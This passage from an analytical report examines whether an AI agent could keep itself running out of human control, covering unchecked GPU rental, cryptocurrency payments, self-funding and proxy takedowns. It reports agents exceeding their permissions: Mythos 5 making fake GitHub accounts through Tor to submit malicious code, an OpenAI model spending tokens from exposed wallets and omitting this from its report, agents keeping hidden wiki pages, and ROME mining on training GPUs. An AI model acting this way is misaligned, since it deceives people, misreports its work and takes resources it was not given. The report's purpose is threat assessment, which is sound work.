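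The cheapest cards carry other risks. A renter cannot inspect the machine, and many consumer and workstation GPUs on these marketplaces have no built-in way for the renter to verify which chip they are, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026). A seller could supply a slower chip than the agent paid for or run it in a different country than advertised. Such cards may also lack the sealed hardware that would protect the agent's keys.

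The evidence suggests that sellers with few checks could supply enough GPUs for many agents that each need only one, but for only a handful of copies of the largest open-weight models. The estimate for the largest models would be too low if there were a large, unlisted supply of linked GPUs.

### Whether a small model would be enough

People who think the markets are enough can reply that an agent doesn't need Kimi K3. A 27-billion-parameter model runs on one gaming GPU and, at one byte per parameter, takes about 36 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. Kimi K3 would take about 62 hours at the same speed, and more than half an hour even on a connection a hundred times faster. An agent with a small model could therefore replace lost copies much faster and at lower cost.

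Sceptics answer that a small model would be worse at keeping itself running. A persistent agent has to get thousands of steps right, or at least detect its mistakes. An agent that handles each step correctly 99% of the time and cannot repair errors has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. A small difference in reliability can therefore greatly change how long an agent lasts, although one that saves its work and restarts after a failure would lose much less.

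An agent needs more ability if someone is trying to stop it. Renting a server or restarting a crashed program stays about as hard from year to year, so small models will eventually be able to do these tasks if they keep improving. But evading a skilled investigator gets harder as the investigator's tools improve. A model that always trails the best by a year could therefore remain unable to evade investigators, even after it became fully able to keep itself running when nobody was looking for it.

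However, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This suggests that a model some months behind the best can still do harm, but it is weak evidence that small models can, since *SWE-Serve* ran the preceding version, GLM-5.2, on eight GB200s. Researchers have also found that small models with specialised hacking software can beat larger models without it at attacking computer networks. This is stronger evidence for small models, though breaking into a network is a narrower task than staying in business for months.

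An agent could also combine the two, using a small model for routine work and renting GPUs to run a large one for hard problems. An hour on 40 H100s would cost about $141 at October's median advertised price, which a modest income might cover occasionally. But the agent would need those GPUs at short notice, and on-demand GPUs were scarce for much of 2026. It would have to rely on its small model until some became available.

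### Counting the GPUs

Researchers could measure the supply of GPUs available without customer checks by trying to rent from every seller they could find within the same few days, recording what each seller asked about the customer and how many linked GPUs it could deliver. To avoid counting resold machines twice, they could use the method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, which identifies a GPU by tiny differences in the timing of its parts. In the paper's test, this timing pattern stayed stable while an RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours. Researchers would still have to check whether it stays the same from one rental to the next.

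Providers' records could supply another count. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report twice a year how much computing each customer used. The companies would calculate this from the number and speed of the processors, how long they ran and how much of their capacity the customer used, and support it with billing records. The proposal is meant to enforce export restrictions, but if the reports also stated whether the provider had verified each customer's identity, they would show how much computing goes to unidentified customers. Sellers who avoid asking for names would probably be the least willing to report, so auditors would need to make test purchases to find what the reports left out.

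If only a few hundred linked H100s could be rented without identity checks, an agent could not avoid those checks and still run many copies of a model like Kimi K3. Twenty thousand would be enough for 500 copies at one byte per parameter, and sceptics would then need an argument other than scarce hardware. Researchers could test the case for small models separately by giving agents that run on small and large models the same budget in a closed simulation and shutting down their hosts at a fixed rate. If the agents on small models lasted as long as those on large ones, the number of H100s for rent would matter much less than the number of gaming GPUs.

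## Whether an agent can open accounts and make payments without a person

To rent most of these resources, an agent needs an account and a way to pay. An agent can now hold and spend cryptocurrency without a person's help, and in a British safety test in July 2026, one opened accounts on a public website under false names. Banks and large cloud companies are much harder to use because they check customers' identities. What an agent can buy therefore depends largely on how many sellers accept payment without asking for a name.

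### What an identity check asks for

A free website may ask only for an email address and the solution to a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Many hosting companies also want a payment card, which works as an indirect identity check because a bank has already verified the cardholder. Banks usually ask for a name, date of birth, address and government ID, and may compare the photo on the ID with a live picture of the applicant. A company opening a bank account has to show its registration papers and name the people who own or control it.

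An agent that answered these questions truthfully would not get an account. A bank account is a contract, and only a legal person can enter into one. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property, owe debts and be sued. If a bank accepted a program as its customer, it would have no one to check against a sanctions list or pursue for an unpaid debt.

A person can open an account for the agent and hand over the password. The bank has then verified the person and knows nothing about the agent. This arrangement can easily fail for a released agent, because banks and payment firms also check existing customers, for example when an account's activity changes. If the bank asks for a new photograph and the person has gone, the agent loses the account. A person who is still around could provide the photograph, but the police could also question them.

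### How models scored on accounts and computing power

RepliBench, the British test of self-replication skills, includes tasks in which a model has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud company. The models tested for its first results, in April 2025, could not pass the identity checks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives later scores for 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The five top scorers did best at getting computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

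A score of 60% is an average, so a model that achieves it may still be unable to open a bank account. Even a model that failed one of the 11 groups every time could score as high as 91%. The institute also simplified the tasks, and warns that a model that succeeds at them might fail at the real ones.

Self-replication also requires several steps to succeed in a row. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages (getting the weights, getting computing power, copying itself and staying in place), it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Ten independent attempts would give it a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a failed one can use up money or make a seller suspicious.

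The institute tested models released up to October 2025, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Repeating the tests with current models would be most useful if the results for identity checks were reported separately, because sellers could still keep most agents out by checking their customers if those checks were the only step models failed. A seller's records of verified customers would be much less reassuring if models passed the checks too.

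### What a wallet does in place of an account

A cryptocurrency wallet that its user controls directly is essentially a secret number, called a private key. Software can generate one in a fraction of a second and calculate from it a public address that can receive money. To spend the money, the software signs a payment with the key. The computers that maintain the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money. They do not check who or what produced the signature, and no company has to approve the wallet.

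A new wallet is empty, however, so somebody has to fund it, or the agent has to earn or steal the money. Companies that exchange ordinary money for cryptocurrency generally have to identify their customers, so an agent can avoid identity checks only if it both receives and spends cryptocurrency. If it holds stablecoins, the issuer may still be able to freeze them.

### Paying for a single request

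Card payments are poorly suited to software. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, cites their high fixed fees, slow settlement and the need to create an account. A payment system called x402 removes the need for an account by letting a program pay for each request as it makes it. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, published the design in May 2025, according to Spark's *x402*. The name comes from the web error code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone almost unused since the 1990s.

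Suppose an agent wants a page of company records that costs five cents. Cloudflare's *x402*, a guide for developers from the internet infrastructure company, describes the exchange in five steps:

1. The agent's software asks the seller's server for the page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and states the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain to use and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the software repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
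4. The server checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain.
5. The server sends the page, together with confirmation that the payment went through.

The buyer needs a wallet but no account or password. According to Base, one of the blockchains that carry these payments, the buyer doesn't need a subscription either. For a service such as inference, whose cost depends on how much text the model generates, the buyer can sign for a maximum amount and the seller charges for what the buyer used.

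Sellers often hand the fourth step to another company, called a facilitator, which checks the payment and passes it to the blockchain without holding the money. Coinbase runs a public facilitator. A facilitator could presumably refuse payments from a wallet it distrusted, but the seller could switch to another facilitator or check payments itself. A freeze by the token's issuer would be a bigger obstacle, because the agent could not spend the frozen balance with any seller.

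x402 does not require sellers to serve anonymous customers. A hosting company could accept x402 payments and still ask for a passport. The system removes the need for a bank account or card, but this helps an agent only if the seller does not require identification.

According to Spark, Coinbase had counted 165 million x402 payments, worth about $50 million, and 69,000 active agents by April 2026. That is about 30 cents a payment and $725 an agent. At $1 an hour, $725 would rent one cheap GPU for roughly a month. A few large customers may skew these averages, but most of the payments must have been for small things such as data, and most of the agents presumably worked for somebody.

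That lawful traffic could still help an unmonitored agent, because sellers will get used to customers that are programs. The AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 publicly listed financial tools for agents and found that those released between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let agents carry out transactions, while earlier ones mostly let them read data.

### An agent built to pay its own rent

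A payment system does little to help an agent survive unless someone sells servers through it. Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source project from February 2026, combines an agent that must pay its own costs with a company that sells it what it needs. Its developers describe an Automaton as an AI that can earn enough to keep itself running and copy itself "without needing a human".

A person starts the agent by running the program, which on its first run generates a wallet for the agent and signs a message with the wallet's key. The signature proves to Conway's service that the agent controls the wallet, and the service issues an access code in return. The person then names the agent, gives it a first instruction, and enters their own wallet address. From then on, the agent uses the access code much as a human customer uses a username and password.

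Conway offered virtual servers, domain names and access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot, all payable in stablecoins. It required no identity check or human registration, according to *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article in the cryptocurrency publication Bankless. Bankless added that nobody had yet verified whether the service could deliver at a meaningful scale. The project's creator had just bought more physical servers and planned to expand model access, which suggests capacity was still small.

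When an Automaton runs low on money, it switches to a cheaper model, drops inessential tasks and checks on things less often. Close to zero, it uses its model as little as possible and looks for any source of income, and at zero it stops. An Automaton that earns enough can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a copy of itself with instructions it has written.

Conway also gave its agents three ranked rules. An Automaton must not harm people or break into systems, even to survive. It must earn its money through honest work, and it must not deceive anyone. The agent can rewrite the rest of its own code, but not these rules, and its creator can inspect every change. But the licence allows anyone to modify the program, so somebody who wanted a dishonest agent could remove the rules before starting it.

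Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the project. He argued that agents like this lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI, and that Ethereum, the blockchain on which an Automaton's wallet is based, should provide guardrails instead. Nader Dabit, a developer, replied that experimentation was in the spirit of cryptocurrency. Bankless agreed partly with each and wanted more such experiments in controlled settings.

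### Who could still switch an Automaton off

An Automaton has no human account holder, but it depends on several companies that could stop it or make it much less capable. The table is based on Conway's published design.

| Who | What they could do | What the agent would need afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The person who started it | Stop the program if it runs on their own computer, or send no more money | A rented server and an income |
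| Conway | Shut down its servers and cancel its access code | Another seller that accepts its money, and a copy of its files stored elsewhere |
| Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Refuse requests for their models that come through Conway | A different model |
| The stablecoin's issuer | Freeze the balance in its wallet | Money in some other form |
| Conway's own suppliers | Cut off the building, network or hardware that Conway uses | The same as if Conway had closed |

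Conway has the most control because it supplies both the server and access to the models. If it cut off an agent's access, the agent could not use a model to decide its next step unless it had already arranged another supplier.

The model companies would have a harder time stopping one particular agent. They sell to Conway, so they may not know which of its customers sent a request. They could ask Conway to find the agent, or refuse to serve Conway, which would also cut off every harmless Automaton. Even then, Conway could offer Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot cannot recall. But somebody would still have to run it on GPUs, and an agent that had relied on a stronger model might do its work badly with a weaker one.

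An Automaton that copied itself would still depend on Conway, because all the copies would normally run on Conway's servers. A single decision by Conway, or its bankruptcy, could end them all. This puts the Automaton at the second level of the scale that Qu and colleagues use, where an agent may cover its own costs but loses everything if it loses its host. It could reach the third level only if other sellers offered similar services and it kept copies with them.

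Each Automaton registers its identity on a public blockchain so that other agents can find and verify it. Investigators could use the same register, so the design is poorly suited to an agent that wants to hide. Such an agent would have to skip registration, which would make it harder for honest customers to trust.

### Accounts that agents opened during a British test

The AI Security Institute wrote in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In the incidents that became public in 2026, agents tried to get smaller things that their tasks seemed to require, such as an account, a few tokens or somewhere to leave a message.

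The best evidence about accounts comes from the AI Security Institute's tests, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute tested seven models in 122 runs on hacking challenges in simulated networks. It gave the agents open internet access, mainly so that they could download tools, and had the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

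In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Willison (2026), a software developer writing about the institute's technical report, says the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. The agent opened one account to submit the code and another to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it opened its accounts through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the project's maintainer refused the code and GitHub suspended the agent's account.

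The incident shows that an agent can invent a person, keep up the pretence in conversation and use a second invented person to support the first. In METR's 2023 tests, agents often failed to open even an email account. But anyone can open a GitHub account for free without showing an identity document, so the incident doesn't show whether Mythos 5 could have passed a bank's checks.

Agents can also reuse each other's accounts. In the institute's tests, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A group of agents may therefore need only one member that can get through a sign-up page, though a single suspension can then affect them all.

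On July 28 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, which was meant to hide the agent, and they stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun about three days earlier, on July 25. The institute had nothing in place to watch the tests as they ran, so detection depended on its general security monitoring.

How far the agents disobeyed is debatable. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) read the published instructions and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. The AI Security Institute concedes that it never told the agents to leave real people alone, and that mistakes in some instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The institute is also unsure when the agents understood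 that the people were real. This uncertainty matters much more for judging the model's intentions than its abilities, because GitHub opened the accounts either way.

### Money and message boards that agents found

A month earlier, an OpenAI research model had spent tokens that did not belong to it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the model to update a trading app and get it running on a test version of Ethereum, where tokens have little real value. The model needed tokens to pay fees, but OpenAI had given it neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend. It first tried to get free tokens from developer services. When that failed, it checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases were already public and paid from one that held enough.

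The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission. It decided the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then left the payment out of its final report, and OpenAI found out only three months later, during an audit. The sum was trivial, but the model had overcome its lack of money without dealing with any seller. The blockchain accepted its signature because it checks only the key, so it would also accept a signature made with an agent's own key.

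Other agents found free places to store and exchange information. In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had traded answers to a timed test through a little-used German programming wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used the wiki for roughly two months, although the edits dated by SiliconANGLE span about four weeks, from May 24 to June 22. When a moderator began deleting their pages, backup pages appeared. The agents also kept pages that helped them tell when their sessions were about to end.

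Volunteers have since searched for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. They found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not tell who ran most of the agents. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki when Axios reported this, so the evidence from the other sites is weaker.

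The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used other people's accounts as relays. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that they used exposed credentials to enter at least four outside services. They also obtained some processing power without any account by running code in a workspace belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They could do this because the customer's application accepted commands from anyone.

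Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that an agent called ROME diverted GPUs meant for its own training to mining cryptocurrency, without any instruction to do so. ROME's developers were paying for the GPUs, so the agent didn't need a customer account or a budget to start mining.

No agent in these incidents bought anything from a criminal market. They used free accounts, exposed credentials, a stranger's wallet and their developers' hardware, which fits the view that buying is secondary. But the incidents are weak evidence for that view, because the OpenAI model that needed tokens had no money, and the agents in the institute's tests were trying to solve a puzzle and had no reason to look for a server that would last a year. An agent that had money and needed to keep running for a long time might well prefer to pay, since the accounts and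 pages in these cases tended not to last once somebody noticed them.

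## Whether an agent could earn more than it costs to run

An agent can pay its own way only if it earns, on average, at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues write this as a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a month, and the terms on the right are its running costs over the same period.

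### A monthly budget

A month has about 730 hours, so an agent that rents GPUs to run its own copy of a model has roughly this monthly bill:

cost = 730 × GPUs × price per GPU-hour + hosting + gigabytes of proxy traffic × price per gigabyte

At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the GPUs alone would cost $14,600 a month for one eight-GPU server, $91,250 for 50 GPUs and $365,000 for 200. The table uses October's median advertised price for an H100, which was higher, at $3.53 an hour. It also covers a small model running on one RTX 5090 gaming card, which rented for a median of $0.72 an hour in November, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. For each GPU, the table includes one server at $105 a month (three times the old MaxiDed price) and 90 gigabytes of residential proxy traffic at $4 a gigabyte.

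| Hardware | Processors | Servers | Proxy traffic | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | $526 | $105 | $360 | $991 |
| Eight H100s | $20,615 | $840 | $2,880 | $24,335 |
| 50 H100s | $128,845 | $5,250 | $18,000 | $152,095 |
| 200 H100s | $515,380 | $21,000 | $72,000 | $608,380 |

Fifty H100s could hold one copy of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, and 200 could hold five.

GPUs make up 85% of the bill in the three H100 cases, even with a generous allowance for proxies. At the lowest rate sellers advertised in August, the eight-GPU agent would pay $353 for proxy traffic instead of $2,880. The GPU price affects the bill much more. Eight H100s would cost $16,002 a month at October's price for completed rentals, $2.74 per GPU-hour, and $22,893 at Sarı's November median of $3.92. The difference is nearly twice what the agent would spend on servers and proxies together. Only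 the agent on a gaming card spends an amount on servers and proxies comparable to what it spends on its GPU.

An agent could cut its largest cost by renting capacity that the provider may take back at any time. Sarı finds that such rentals cost a median of 46% less for GPUs of the H100's generation. An agent that saved its work often could use them despite the interruptions.

Sarı's figures also allow a rough test of the sceptics' argument that lawful agents would undercut an outlaw agent. Customers who reserve H100s in advance pay a median of $3.26 an hour, so an agent renting on demand pays about 20% more. The two medians come from different sets of providers, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. A 20% disadvantage would make an outlaw agent unprofitable where competition had removed nearly all the profit, but not where sellers still charged twice their costs.

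Qu and colleagues expect running costs to fall, which would make more tasks profitable, but GPU rents have risen so far. Between October 2024 and November 2026, Sarı's median hourly rent rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest generation of GPUs and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the H100's generation. Any saving has to come from models that do the same work with less computing, or from newer chips that do enough extra work to justify their price.

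### What idle processors cost

A rented GPU costs the same whether or not the agent has any work, while an agent that buys a company's model output pays only for the steps it takes. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* puts one step at about $0.02 with a cheap model and a short text, and about $0.55 with a leading model and a long one. It assumes that work that would take a person an hour takes an agent 50 to 120 steps, which would cost between $1 and $66. If the agent finished only half its jobs and customers paid only for finished ones, it would have to charge at least twice as much to cover its costs.

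Running the eight-GPU server costs $24,335 a month, whether or not the agent has work. Even at $66 for an hour's worth of work, an agent could buy about 369 hours' worth for the same money. An agent with few customers would usually save money by buying model output instead of running its own weights, though it would then depend on the company selling it.

With enough customers, the server could earn more than it costs. It costs about $33 an hour in total and can work on many jobs at once. If it handled 20 at a time, each would need to bring in only $1.67 an hour to cover the cost. Records of agents that have tried to support themselves suggest that finding 20 paying customers is much harder than doing the work.

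### What self-funding agents report

The most detailed public diary is samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, in which an AI agent records its own finances. The $50 came from one client, for whom the agent built a bot in its second week. After that it earned nothing. Two publishing platforms closed its accounts without giving a reason, and a job market for agents rejected all its bids. It also advertised its services on another site but got no jobs.

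The spending figure is probably too high. It equals 79 days at $30 a day, but on day 58 the same agent wrote in *What $15 a Day Buys You* that its daily budget was $15. If the budget doubled only after that, the agent could have spent at most $1,500. Its earnings would then have covered about 3% of its costs instead of 2%.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a more positive account of what appears to be the same agent. It relays a social media thread about a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each. Five ran out of money and one survived. But $600 plus $50 in earnings would have lasted only 43 days at $15 a day, and this agent was still running on day 79, so somebody must have given it more money.

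Another agent's ledger, kai-familiar's *Agent Economics*, lists about 19,950 satoshis in tips, which would be worth about $20 if a bitcoin cost $100,000. The agent's paid services had no customers, and its operator covers the cost of the model. Most of that cost comes from reading files and checking on things, which means much of the money produces nothing the agent could sell.

An agent called Fortune Cat published an account after running for more than 230 hours on Conway, the service that sells servers and model access to agents for stablecoins. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* lists "revenue models that actually work" but reports no revenue. Fortune Cat had about $7.61 of credit left. It had started 371 worker agents, none of which was still running, and some had stopped because it had given them too little money.

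These are single cases, and nobody has audited them. Language models wrote all three accounts, and each includes a request for money or mentions ways to send it, which may have encouraged an emphasis on hardship. The agents also ran on older or cheaper models than the best available now. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many Conway agents cover their costs. A researcher could attempt one, since the agents register on a public blockchain and anyone can see what their wallets receive. It would be difficult, though, to separate customers' payments from gifts, creators' funding, and payments between copies of the same agent.

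### Current models running real businesses

A test in December 2026 removed some of these doubts. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, had three leading models each start five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business received $1,000, an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. The models could not ask people for help or send unsolicited sales messages.

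All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and together they made only 12 sales. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales and lost an average of $203 per business. Google's Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost an average of $256. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales and had the smallest average loss, $89.

The test lasted only 77 hours, and many businesses that later succeed lose money in their first three days. The models had a bank account and card payments, which an unmonitored agent would struggle to get, so lack of access to these cannot explain the result. The models could build a shop but attracted few buyers.

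Andon Labs has run a physical shop in San Francisco, managed by an agent called Luna, for longer and with similar results. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reports that the shop had taken only $2,000. One of the founders said Luna could choose stock, set prices and find staff, but perhaps lacked "a strategic element". In September the shop was still losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Slashdot also reports that an earlier AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after newspaper reporters talked it into giving away all its stock. An agent with no operator would have nobody to stop such losses.

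Agents may do better with a business that already has customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at one of the three businesses grew by 127.7% under an AI agent. Revenue at another was still 3% below its level at purchase. These figures are for revenue, not profit. A company had also bought the businesses and put the agent in charge. The first result is still the best sign so far that an agent can increase sales.

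Trading would particularly suit an agent without an operator, because trading requires a wallet but no customers. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded novelty coins for 21 days with their users' real money. A second group traded from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Neither group showed any skill at predicting prices, and the second lost money and did worse than ordinary retail traders. The first group all used the same open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, so a stronger model might do better, though it would also be trading against other people's stronger models.

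Simulations can cover much longer periods than tests with real money. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has each model run an online shop for a simulated year and compares its final assets with its starting stake. *Business Arena* (2026), which simulates a shop that sells to other businesses, warns that agents may score well by exploiting shortcuts in the simulator. Profits in a simulation would therefore be weaker evidence than a few months of profits from real customers.

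### Crime as income

Criminals take very large sums compared with an agent's budget. One percent of the $62 million that victims lost in the Media Land case would pay to run eight H100s for about two years. AI also makes some fraud cheaper. In one experiment, fully automated phishing messages aimed at particular people worked as well as messages written by experts, at a thirtieth of the cost.

Using stolen money is harder than stealing it. According to a March 2026 assessment of fully autonomous hacking agents, laundering is the key constraint on criminal income. The money has to reach an account the agent controls, through a route that hides its source. In the banking system, this usually requires people or companies willing to receive the money and pass it on. They may keep it, report the agent or get caught, and the bank may freeze the payment before they can move it.

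North Korean workers who took remote IT jobs at more than 320 companies used AI tools to get hired and to do most of the work they were paid for. But the scheme still depended on people, including some in the United States who looked after the laptops that made the workers appear to be there.

People who think crime could fund an agent can point to the North Korean hackers who stole $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange ByBit and laundered $160 million of it within 48 hours. Sceptics reply that these hackers worked for a state, which could give them staff, experience and protection from arrest that an agent on its own would lack.

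That is a good reason to doubt that an agent could launder $160 million. But even the 200-GPU agent needs less than half a percent of that each month, and the eight-GPU agent needs about $24,000. If its suppliers took cryptocurrency, the agent would not have to move the money through a bank, though its payments could still be traced and its stablecoins frozen. The need to launder money is therefore a strong constraint on fraud that pays out in ordinary money, but a weaker one on small thefts of cryptocurrency.

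An agent that stole processing power would need less money. It would pay only for the servers and proxies in the eight-GPU budget, which cost $3,720 a month. This supports the view that buying is secondary.

### Gifts and sponsors

The best-known agent to become rich, Terminal of Truths (usually called Truth Terminal), did so through gifts. It built a following online, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000. An anonymous user gave it the memecoins that made it a millionaire on paper.

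Andreessen's gift would pay to run the agent on a gaming card for about four years, on eight H100s for two months, or on 200 H100s for two and a half days. The agent's coins are harder to value because selling them could drive down the price. If it could sell a million dollars' worth without doing so, the money would pay for eight H100s for more than three years.

Truth Terminal was close to performance art, and much of its appeal was its novelty. Later agents that asked for support have received little. The agent samiopenlife sells a $5 collection of essays, and kai-familiar's tips come to perhaps $20. Gifts could pay for an unusual agent's first months, but they are an unreliable source of income for ongoing costs.

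A regular sponsor is more dependable, and most of the agents in these accounts seem to have one. But a sponsor's money makes an agent harder to stop only if the sponsor is determined to keep it running.

### What break-even would look like

The monthly budget leaves out tools, payment fees, failed attempts and rent lost when a host closes an account. If these add a fifth to the budget, an agent would need the following income.

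| Hardware | Break-even income per month | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | $1,190 | $39 |
| Eight H100s | $29,200 | $960 |
| 50 H100s | $182,500 | $6,000 |
| 200 H100s | $730,000 | $24,000 |

The agent behind samiopenlife earned about 63 cents a day. Many people earn $39 a day from freelance work, so a small agent could plausibly earn that much with one or two regular clients. At the high end, $730,000 a month is nearly $9 million a year, which few new companies earn.

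An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money in a bad month, so it also needs savings. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulated a fleet of file-sharing servers that pay their own rent and buy new servers when they have money to spare. The fleet kept going when it had simulated income, but with only a starting sum it grew at first and then ran out of money within months. An agent that copied itself before it had customers would use up its savings sooner than one that waited.

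For the two smaller cases, good evidence of break-even would be six months of complete accounts in which the creator added no money and payments from unconnected customers exceeded all spending, including the cost of the model. A sponsor could test this by publicly ending all support for an agent and letting others watch its wallet. The agent would have reached break-even if, six months later, it was still paying for its own processors from income rather than savings.

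An agent with 50 or 200 H100s would spend millions of dollars a year, so GPU providers' billing records could reveal it even if it published nothing. If the money came from crime, the evidence would more likely come from traced payments or a seized server. Investigators would then have to establish that no person was directing the agent or moving its money, because a criminal might profit from using an agent that could not make a profit alone.

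## What takedowns and sanctions have done to supply

An agent that could pay for these services would still need its suppliers to stay in business. Since 2024, police and technology companies have closed or damaged three of the largest residential proxy networks and several bulletproof hosts. In most cases the sellers returned or rivals replaced them, sometimes within hours. An agent would be a customer, and customers often fared worse than the sellers.

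Three measures help compare these cases. Capacity removed is the amount of service that customers can no longer buy from anyone. Time to recovery is how long supply takes to return to its old level. The third measure is the change in price or reliability for customers. A takedown can look like a success by one measure and a failure by another, because a seller may lose all its devices while its rivals go on selling access to most of them.

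An early takedown, in 2024, targeted 911 S5, a residential proxy network that had included more than 19 million household IP addresses. Those addresses had accumulated over years, so the number on sale on any one day must have been much smaller. A lasting shortage should have raised residential proxy prices, but they fell steeply between 2023 and 2025.

### IPIDEA: back within hours, back to full size in five months

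In late January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, which *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* (Uren, 2026) describes as the world's largest residential proxy network. *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (Help Net Security) reports that in one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 threat groups using the network, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

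According to SecurityWeek's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Proxy Network*, IPIDEA controlled its household devices in two steps. An app containing IPIDEA's code first contacted a web domain to get the address of a server, then connected to that server. There were about 7,400 of these servers, and the number changed daily with demand. The domains were the better target because taking down the servers one at a time would have been slow.

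Google obtained court orders to take down the domains used to control devices in IPIDEA's network and to advertise the service. Cloudflare helped stop the domains from resolving. Google also set Play Protect, the security software built into certified Android devices, to remove IPIDEA's code, and shared technical details with other platforms, police and researchers. Google had found more than 600 Android apps and 3,075 Windows files that connected to the network. Uren cites a Wall Street Journal report that these steps would cut off more than nine million Android devices from the network.

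Lumen, which can observe botnets through the internet traffic it carries, found that IPIDEA restored service within hours but lost many of its public storefronts, about a third of its traffic and a quarter of its hijacked addresses for months. Its operators were testing new control servers in late March and had moved their devices to them by mid-May. The botnet took about five months to regain its capacity, passing its January size in early July.

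The size of the initial loss is less certain. Lumen also reports that IPIDEA has grown to almost ten million addresses a day, roughly six million more than just after the takedown, which implies about four million in late January. If that was what remained after a 25% loss, IPIDEA started with about 5.3 million and is now nearly twice its original size. If it has only just passed its original size, it must have lost about 60% at first, and the 25% would be the loss that remained after a quick partial rebound.

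IPIDEA stayed in business during those months partly by selling access to other companies' devices. Lumen found links between IPIDEA and at least four other large proxy services, none of which the takedown affected. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses also appeared in competing providers' pools. A customer who already had an account with one of those competitors could probably have kept using many of the same home connections.

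The takedown also affected networks that Google had not targeted. One Chinese-run botnet shrank between February and May, probably because it had relied on the same channels to spread its malware. Another moved all its control servers, most of which had been in the United States, to Chinese addresses about a month after the action. An American court order would now have much less effect on it. Takedowns may therefore make the surviving sellers harder to reach next time.

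### NetNut: a seller lost almost everything, and the market lost little

Some of IPIDEA's customers seem to have moved to NetNut. Benjamin Brundage, the founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, told Krebs on Security (2026) that NetNut "gained significant popularity after the IPIDEA takedown". He considered the two networks comparable in size, quality and price. Customers who switched lost NetNut too, just over five months after the IPIDEA takedown.

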